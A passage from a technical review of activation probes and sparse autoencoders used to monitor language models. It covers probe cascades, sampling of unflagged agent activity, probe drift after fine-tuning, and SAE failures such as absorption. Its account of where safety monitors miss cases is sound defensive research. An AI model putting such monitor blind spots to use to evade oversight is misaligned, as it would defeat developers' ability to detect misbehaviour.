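| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe saves so much compute because the small classifier in the earlier cascade had to process everything and used about 77% of that cascade's compute. A linear probe needs under a million arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

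The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate published for the original system. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less often. The systems guarded different models, so small differences between these rates mean little.

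A cascade cannot catch a harmful conversation that its probe fails to flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of a system that monitors the company's own agents for misbehaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI tunes the probes to miss as little as possible and sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Some of the most sensitive work, including reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models, goes straight to that layer.

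Checking a random sample of the conversations a probe passes gives an estimate of how many harmful ones it missed, but the estimate is imprecise when misses are rare. If the probe has passed 10 harmful conversations, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing none of them.

### When the model changes

A probe's direction depends on the weights of the model that produced its training activations, and developers often change those weights later. Duan (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them to updated versions of each model. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The study made 2,520 comparisons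 across four concepts, six layers and five probes per layer.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

As expected, the activations hardly move under quantisation, which is designed to preserve what the model computes. Fine-tuning is not designed to do this, but the information usually survives it too. In 42 comparisons, the old probes lost performance because their directions no longer matched the model, and new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss.

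The amount of damage also depended on the concept. These figures cover all the updates together.

| Concept | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 57% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful request | 36% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 21% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
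| Unsafe request, or one that only looks unsafe | 8% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

The high-stakes probes look fairly stable by AUROC but lost the most performance at a false positive rate of 1%, so someone who checked only AUROC could miss a serious loss. Separately, if the scores shift after an update, an unchanged threshold will no longer give the false positive rate it was set for.

Duan also tried to predict how much an update would damage a probe before testing the probe on the updated model. Regression models estimated the change in AUROC from the type of update, the concept, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and measurements of its activations, such as the distance between the two classes. The baselines were simple averages from past updates, such as the average fall for a given layer and concept. For a family of updates left out of the training data, the regression predictions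 had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best average. For a model left out of the training data, the regression improved little on the best average (0.67 compared with 0.64). The predictions can help a team decide which probes to test first, but they cannot replace the tests.

Duan's repair needs no labels. The team runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that brings each new activation x′ close to the old one. The old probe then scores Ax′ instead of x′. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them by Duan's standard, which required only recovering half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. Typical results were much better. For personal information, AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 from an original 0.855, and the repair restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted to shuffled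 pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on pairing old and new activations correctly.

These results come from two fairly small models and a few updates, and many of the 2,520 comparisons share the same update. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to act on, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Duan also judged the repairs by AUROC rather than by the share of positives caught at a low false positive rate. A cautious rule for revalidation would be:

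1. After any fine-tuning, however small, retest every probe on labelled examples before release. After quantisation, test a sample of the probes.
2. Compare the share of positives caught at the false positive rate the monitor runs at. With 200 positives and a catch rate near 90%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a fall of 10 points will show clearly.
3. Reset the threshold using recent ordinary traffic processed by the updated model.
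4. If a probe has got worse, realign its activations and repeat the tests. If it is still worse, retrain it on labelled activations from the new model.

The team should save the old model's activations on a fixed set of prompts, since realignment requires them. It should also recheck the threshold regularly, even when the model has not changed, because new kinds of traffic can alter the false positive rate.

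## Training a sparse autoencoder and recognising its failures

Unlike a monitoring probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without labels. It is trained to reconstruct the model's activations accurately from few active units, but some SAEs do this and still describe the model badly. Much of the work on SAE design since 2023 has been meant to prevent this.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

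The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent strengths f, and the decoder turns that list into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each latent has an encoder direction, which is its row of W_enc, and a decoder direction, which is its column of W_dec, and the two can differ. The encoder direction gives the latent's score on x, which determines when the latent is active. The decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The two b's are constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the scores to zero.

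The first SAEs for language models, from 2023, used ReLU for σ, which replaces negative scores with zero, and minimised

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which sums the strengths of all M latents and so trains the SAE to use few of them.

### The procedure

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe how they trained a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Both follow roughly these steps:

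1. **Choose the site.** An ordinary SAE reads one place in the model. McDougall and colleagues cover three places in every layer: the attention output, the perceptron (MLP) output and the residual stream. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual stream for finding features tied to a behaviour.
2. **Choose the width and L0.** The width is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on one token. *Qwen-Scope* mostly uses 16 latents per activation dimension and an L0 of 50 or 100. For Gemma 3 4B, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* suggests a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.
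3. **Collect activations.** The builder runs the model on text like its training data and rescales the activations to a standard size. *Qwen-Scope* discards extremely large activations, which often come from the first token of an input.
4. **Train.** McDougall and colleagues use batches of 4,096 activations and raise the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps. They keep every decoder direction at length 1. Without this rule, an SAE with an L1 penalty could halve a latent's strength, double the length of its direction and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.
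5. **Check for dead latents**, which are never active.
6. **Label the latents** from the texts on which they are most active.

For models tuned to follow instructions, McDougall and colleagues start from the SAE for the original model and continue training it on conversations. The prompts come from public datasets, and the Gemma model generates the replies.

A latent that is never active gets no signal from the reconstruction error, so it stays dead. *Qwen-Scope* adds a small auxiliary loss, with a weight of 1/32, to revive dead latents, and reports that almost none remain in most of its SAEs. Without such measures, many latents can be dead. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-9B with only 10 million tokens. About 76% of the latents were ever active at a width of 16,384, and about 52% at 65,536. Quadrupling the width therefore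 increased the number of latents that were ever active from about 12,500 to 34,000.

Some latents have the opposite fault and are active on too many tokens to mean anything specific. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for these and eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

A builder usually labels a latent by giving a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and asking what they have in common. A builder who already has a concept in mind can more quickly compare average latent strengths on texts with and without it. *Qwen-Scope* also starts from a model's error and looks for the latents involved. When a Qwen model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt, the researchers ranked the latents by their strength on that reply and found one for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese.

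The strongest examples show what a latent responds to most but leave out the texts on which it should have been active and was not. This makes several of the failures below hard to see.

### Why the L1 penalty gave way to other designs

The L1 penalty makes active latents too weak. Suppose an activation contains one feature with strength s, and the SAE has a latent with exactly the right direction. It chooses the latent's strength f to minimise

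(s − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 gets a latent strength of 1.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 gets zero. The penalty was meant to determine which latents are active, but it also lowers the strength of the active ones.

Gated SAEs, from 2024, separate the two decisions. One part of the encoder decides whether a latent is active, another estimates its strength, and the penalty applies only to the first. JumpReLU SAEs, from the same year, give each latent its own threshold θ. A score above θ passes unchanged, and a lower one becomes zero. The penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths:

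L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

A slight change to a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the count provides no useful gradient for training. The method therefore estimates a gradient from scores in a narrow band around the threshold. McDougall and colleagues also replace the plain count with its squared distance from a target L0, so the builder can choose the L0 directly.

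TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they keep only the k highest scores for each token and set the rest to zero. This gives a simple token as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK lets the number vary between tokens by keeping the B × k highest scores across a batch of B tokens. The table applies each rule to the same invented scores for two tokens.

| Rule | First token: 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | Second token: 2, 0.4, 0.3, −1 |
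|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.4, 0.3 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 0.4 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |

TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token, so it can drop a score of 3 on one token and keep a score of 0.4 on another. After training, BatchTopK switches to one fixed threshold for all latents, because otherwise the latents active on a token would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

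### Absorption

None of these rules prevents absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops responding to particular cases of it. Let p = (1, 0) be the model's direction for "starts with S" and c = (0, 1) its direction for the word "short". The activation for "sun" is p = (1, 0), and the activation for "short", which also starts with S, is p + c = (1, 1).

A dictionary with p and c as its latents describes this correctly, but needs two active units for "short". Now replace c by (p + c)/√2 = (0.71, 0.71):

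| Latents | "sun" | "short" | Active on "short" | Sum of strengths on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | p = 1 | p = 1, c = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | p = 1 | second latent = 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. The second uses fewer units and less total strength, so every sparsity rule above favours it. In the second dictionary, the S latent must be inactive on "short". An encoder direction of (1, −1) achieves this by giving "sun" a score of 1 and "short" a score of 0. The S latent's decoder direction is still (1, 0), so it looks like a perfect latent for "starts with S".

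*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) first showed this in an SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate whenever the more specific one was present. The other two features were unaffected.

Chanin and colleagues then found the same failure in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B from the first *Gemma Scope*, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released in August 2024. One latent activates on most words that begin with S, but on "short" a latent for that word activates instead. The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But the "short" latent activates about five times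 as strongly on "short" as the S latent does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared once they had removed the S direction from that latent, so it came from this small component.

To measure how common absorption is, they proceed as follows for each letter:

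1. Train a logistic regression probe for the first letter, and find the latents that best represent it.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly and on which all of those latents are silent.
3. Remove other latents one at a time and find the one that most affects the model's spelling of the letter.
4. Count an absorption if that latent clearly has the largest effect and its direction overlaps with the probe's.
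5. Divide the count by the number of words with that first letter that the probe identified.

Every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, which was more frequent in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. The measured rates are probably underestimates, because the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent is only weaker than it should be. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. After that layer, the model has already copied the letter to a later token, so removing a latent at the word itself has little effect.

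Missed cases matter most when someone uses a latent as a detector. A deception latent that misses an unknown set of cases would be a poor monitor, even if all of its strongest examples were deceptive.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested dolls, address absorption by ordering the latents and asking the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B, with nested levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss adds up the error at every level:

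L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In the example, suppose the first level contains only the S latent. If that latent is inactive on "short", the first level reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), and the squared error is 2. If it is active, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the squared error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss every time the word occurs, whereas in an ordinary SAE it adds nothing.

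The table compares Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Computing five reconstructions made training take about 50% longer. The difference in absorption is too large to be an accident, although it comes from one layer of one model and one kind of concept, the first letter of a word. Bussmann and colleagues also report gains on two tests of how cleanly an SAE isolates a concept, but Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that scores on both can fall as an SAE trains.

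The SAEs in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025) combine JumpReLU with a version of the Matryoshka loss, while those in *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) use plain TopK. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) still uses BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as baselines. SAEs with an L1 penalty are now mainly of historical interest, though many published results come from them.

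### Splitting and composition

Splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, a punctuation latent may become separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each has a clear meaning, but the larger dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, a concept the model may well use.

Chanin and colleagues measure splitting by training a probe on the best k latents and then adding one more. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count the concept as split. In one Gemma SAE, the letter L had separate latents for "L" and "l", and using both raised F1 by between 0.05 and 0.1. They do not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and can be combined to recover the general concept. Absorption is worse because the cases the main latent misses are scattered over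 other latents whose labels don't indicate them.

A related fault, composition, merges independent concepts. Suppose the model represents shapes that are red or blue and square or triangular. An SAE with four latents could use one for each property, with two active per shape, or one for each combination, such as "red square", with only one active. Training for sparsity therefore favours the combinations. Composition shows up as latents with similar decoder directions, because "red square" and "red triangle" both contain the direction for red. Bussmann and colleagues found substantially less similarity between latents in Matryoshka SAEs.

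### Hedging

Absorption gets worse in wide dictionaries. Hedging happens in narrow ones when there are too few latents for the model's features and two of those features tend to occur together. The SAE then gives one feature a latent and mixes some of the other feature into it.

Take two features, p = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), and a dictionary with room for only one latent. Suppose c is present half the time that p is, so the activations with p are (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. To keep the sums simple, let the latent have strength 1 on both. The squared errors are:

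| Decoder direction | On (1, 0) | On (1, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the correct feature | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5), the mixture | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mixture halves the error. The mixture's strongest examples would still all contain p, so its label would probably be right, but steering with it would also push the model towards c.

To test for hedging, a researcher can add latents to the dictionary, continue training and see whether the old directions move. In the example, a second latent for c would let the first return to (1, 0). A wider dictionary therefore fixes hedging, but it requires more compute and allows more absorption. Matryoshka training still faces this trade-off because its first levels are narrow dictionaries. The first level in Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs has 2,048 latents, fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of the activations it reconstructs. Later levels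 pull the same latents towards cleaner directions, but probably do not eliminate hedging.

### Setting L0 wrongly

An L0 that is too low makes latents represent several concepts at once, and one that is too high makes them respond to things outside their concept. Chanin and colleagues found both effects in latents that detect a word's first letter. At a low L0, most of the words that activated a latent began with its letter, but many other words beginning with that letter did not activate it. At a high L0, the latent was active on most words beginning with its letter, but also on many that began with other letters. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers, and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warn against treating these as the best settings in general, since the results varied from letter to letter.

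In a September 2026 study, Huang and colleagues found another drawback of a high L0 in TopK SAEs. They paraphrased texts and measured sensitivity, the share of latents active on the original that were still active on the paraphrase. The SAEs took their input from layer 8 of GPT-2, and the figures for k are averages over three dictionary widths.

| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a narrow gap at the cutoff |
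|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made much less difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would lead to the least stable setting.

Paraphrasing a text can cause a latent to be lost because the autoencoder keeps only the k latents with the highest scores, which puts a cutoff between the kth score and the next one. With k = 2 and scores of 5, 3.1 and 3.0, a small change in wording can lower the second score to 2.95, so that the third latent replaces the second. The latents closest to the cutoff were lost in 94% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. A latent's distance from the cutoff predicted its loss with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the layer.

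The size of the effect is less certain than the mechanism. In the paper's main comparison, the SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128 had a sensitivity of 0.585, well above the average of 0.497 for that k. Either a high k lowers sensitivity much more in narrow dictionaries, or the results vary a lot between sets of runs. The test also gives the SAE one averaged activation per text, although the SAE was trained on individual tokens. Some rare latents may also represent a particular word, and these should stop activating when a paraphrase removes it.

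Huang and colleagues' repair adds a loss term that, on the paraphrase, keeps the latents that were active on the original text above their closest competitors. The table shows how the sensitivity of rare latents changed.

| Test | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, texts used to choose the repair's settings | 0.585 | 0.707 | +12.3 |
| GPT-2, new texts | 0.467 | 0.555 | +8.8 |
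| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.647 | 0.639 | −0.8 |

The reconstruction error hardly changed. The main extra work is collecting paraphrases and running the model on them. A simpler remedy, which widened the gap at the cutoff for all latents, quadrupled the error, left more than a quarter of the latents dead and reduced sensitivity.

Part of the gain on GPT-2 may also come from latents becoming more likely to stay active whatever the text. The share of all active latents that stayed active after a paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but its margin over the share that stayed active when an unrelated paraphrase replaced the text rose only from 0.238 to 0.248. The share for unrelated texts must therefore have risen by about 0.055, nearly as much as the 0.065 rise for true paraphrases. For now, choosing a moderate k and checking the important latents on paraphrases seems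 safer than relying on the repair.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If latents were the model's own units, a larger dictionary would contain the latents of a smaller one and add new ones. According to Bussmann and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that only about a third of the latents in a dictionary twice the size represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same information as the smaller dictionary, with fewer latents active at once. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and found that many latents were combinations of simpler ones. Chanin and colleagues cite an earlier example in which this method split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

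The usual response to feature splitting was to train SAEs of several widths and compare them, which multiplies the training compute. A Matryoshka SAE has several levels of detail in one dictionary, but the builder still chooses where the levels begin and end. McDougall and colleagues list whether such SAEs resolve splitting as an open question.

Two dictionaries of the same size can also learn different latents if they start from different random weights, a problem Paulo and Belrose examined in 2025. Suppose a dictionary has room for a general punctuation latent and one specialised latent, and that commas and full stops are equally common. A latent for either reduces the loss by the same amount, so the starting weights determine which one the SAE learns. Someone who trained only one SAE might conclude that the model has a feature for commas but none for full stops.

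To measure this dependence, a builder trains a second SAE on the same data with a new seed, finds the decoder direction in it most similar to each latent in the first, and counts the latents that have no close match. Keeping only the latents that recur across several runs makes the findings more reliable, but each run takes as much compute as the first, and the rule may discard real features that some runs missed. McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs trained with extra seeds for some of their settings, so users can make this check without training anything. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same features return in another run or at another L0.

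The seed can also affect which design appears best. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs with three seeds each, on several benchmarks a different design scored highest for each seed.

### The part that the dictionary leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. The remainder, ε = x − x̂, contains whatever the latents did not capture. At an L0 of 40, the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues compared left 28% to 30% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained variance could be noise, or it could include features the model uses.

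One way to test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. This measure can disagree with the amount of variance the SAE leaves unexplained. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream left about as much variance unexplained as SAEs at other sites, but harmed the model's predictions more. This is plausible because every later layer reads the residual stream, whereas replacing one component's output leaves the rest of the stream intact.

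More latents or a higher L0 will reduce the error, with the side effects described above. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their SAEs on the model's predictions:

L = (E + αβD) / (1 + β), where α = E / D

E is the reconstruction error, and D measures how far the model's predictions with x̂ differ from its normal predictions. α, which is treated as a constant during training, puts the two terms on the same scale, so β alone sets their relative importance, and β = 1 weights them equally. Including D directs the SAE towards the parts of the activation that affect the output. It also takes more compute, because each training step has to run the rest of the language model and backpropagate through it.

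Researchers who intervene on latents often add ε back afterwards. Chanin and colleagues did this so that inserting the SAE would not by itself change the model's output. However, whatever the SAE missed is still absent from the latents. If half of a concept lies in ε, removing the concept's latent leaves that half in place, and the experiment will underestimate how much the model relies on the concept.

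### Transcoders and crosscoders

The transcoders that Palit and colleagues used to trace probe scores have the same form as an SAE but a different target, the output of a perceptron layer. If x is the layer's input and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, the loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

A transcoder's latents therefore describe what the layer computes, while an SAE's latents describe what an activation contains. If the attention pattern is held fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is linear, which makes this tracing possible. McDougall and colleagues add a matrix to their transcoders to handle the linear part of the computation, so that the latents can specialise in the rest. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses one transcoder per layer for Qwen-3 models, each with 163,840 latents. It also describes cross-layer transcoders, whose latents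 read the input at one layer and help to predict the outputs of all later perceptron layers. These give simpler traces, but their number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained them only for their two smallest models. A transcoder is useful only if its latents improve on the neurons it replaces, and the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", gives one reason to doubt that they do.

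A crosscoder reconstructs activations from several places with a single set of latents, each of which has a separate decoder direction for every place. If the places are layers of one model, a feature that persists across layers needs only one latent, whereas separate SAEs would each learn a copy. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each model and let each latent read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones, so later activations could not help reconstruct earlier ones. If the places are the same layer in two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, the lengths of a latent's two directions indicate whether both models have the feature. A latent whose direction has zero length in the original model seems to represent something that fine-tuning created.

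An L1 penalty can make a latent look exclusive to the fine-tuned model when the original model also has the feature in a weaker form. This kind of crosscoder penalises a latent's strength multiplied by the length of its direction in each model, which shrinks those lengths. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the original, with λ = 0.4 and the latent's own strength fixed at 1. By the earlier formula, the lengths become 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and zero. TopK and BatchTopK crosscoders avoid this shrinkage because they do not penalise strength. With an existing L1 crosscoder, the researcher can check whether the latent's strength predicts the part of the original model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If it does, fine-tuning probably strengthened an existing feature.

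## Testing whether a sparse autoencoder has found meaningful features

An SAE that passes checks for dead latents, absorption and hedging may still describe the model badly. Nobody knows the model's true features, so researchers can't compare the SAE's latents with them. They rely instead on proxies, measurable properties that a good SAE should have. *SAEBench* (2025) collects many of these proxies and has become the standard set of tests. Since 2025, several studies have examined whether a bad SAE could also pass these tests.

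### The standard metrics

Explained variance compares the SAE's reconstruction error with the error from always predicting the average activation, μ:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

Automated interpretation measures how well a latent can be described in words. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini labels each latent from up to 15 texts, and a second copy uses only the label to predict which of 100 new texts activate the latent. Half of these texts do, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

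Sparse probing tests whether a few latents capture a known concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. It picks the k latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a logistic regression on those latents alone. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 classification tasks instead of 5.

RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact without disturbing others. The researcher copies the strengths of selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) while still saying that its people speak French (the isolation score). The overall score is the average of the two. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so an overall score of 0.5 does not necessarily show that the edit had any effect.

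Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as a profession probe whose training set contains only male doctors and female non-doctors. The researcher removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy this recovers. If the biased probe is 65% accurate on balanced data, an unbiased probe is 85% accurate, and removing the latents raises the biased probe to 75%, then the removal has recovered 10 of the 20 lost percentage points, and the score is 0.5.

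Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses probes for several related classes, such as four professions. The researcher removes the latents that matter most to one probe. If that probe's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the accuracy of the others falls by 4 on average, the score is the difference, 0.16.

Some of these metrics don't test the SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, so that each latent still activated on the same texts but had another latent's direction. The SAE's scores for sparse probing and automated interpretation stayed the same, at about 0.86 and 0.79, while its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A latent with a good description and a high probing score may therefore have a direction that is useless for steering.

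### Tests with known features

Researchers can train an SAE on artificial activations built from features they have chosen, then count how many of those features it finds. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active on each example. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found close matches (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

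In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of examples and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

The SAEs could reconstruct much of the data while finding few of the features, largely because some features occur much more often than others. Here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so a dictionary containing only those could explain roughly half the variance.

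Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovering features from real activations would be even harder, because real features are correlated. But their test also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the overlap between random directions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to the score of a feature with strength 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, even 160 active features would add noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.26. The recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models, but the test does show that a sparse autoencoder can explain 71% of the variance while missing most features.

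Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a larger artificial test, *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. They describe it as a lower bound, since a design that fails when the features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it. Recovery in the table is the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest latent, averaged over all features.

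| Design, with k or target L0 of 20 | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Explained variance ranks the four designs correctly here, but its value is misleading, since a dictionary that explains 80% of the variance can have an average similarity of only 0.32. Its ranking can also be wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which use a more elaborate encoder, reconstruct better by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

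### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed one part at random values:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, so training can adjust when a latent is active only by moving its threshold. The decoder learns normally.
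- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If a metric measures whether training has found meaningful features, ordinary SAEs should score much higher on it than these baselines. In the paper's summary, the scores are close: 0.90 for SAEs against 0.87 for the baselines on automated interpretation, 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on RAVEL.

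These figures use the best baseline for each metric. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
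| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder does well on sparse probing, but Chanin's shuffling experiment showed that sparse probing doesn't use the decoder. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for that metric, and it scores 0.638 against the trained SAE's 0.721. RAVEL does use the decoder, and the frozen decoder scores well below the trained SAE on it. On both metrics, randomising the part of the SAE that the metric depends on clearly lowers the score.

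The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to any chosen feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these latents have almost no chance of lining up fully with a given feature, but a similarity of 0.6 could be enough for a successful edit. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, though even this limit allows a similarity of about 0.3.

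The metrics have a serious weakness, because an SAE with its encoder frozen at random values can score well on them. On sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, this baseline achieved more than 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. About 30% of the baseline's latents also scored above 0.7 for automated interpretation.

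Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the dictionaries are equally good. RAVEL was also nearly uninformative at the other two layers, where trained and frozen dictionaries all scored between 0.48 and 0.54, close to the score for an edit that does nothing.

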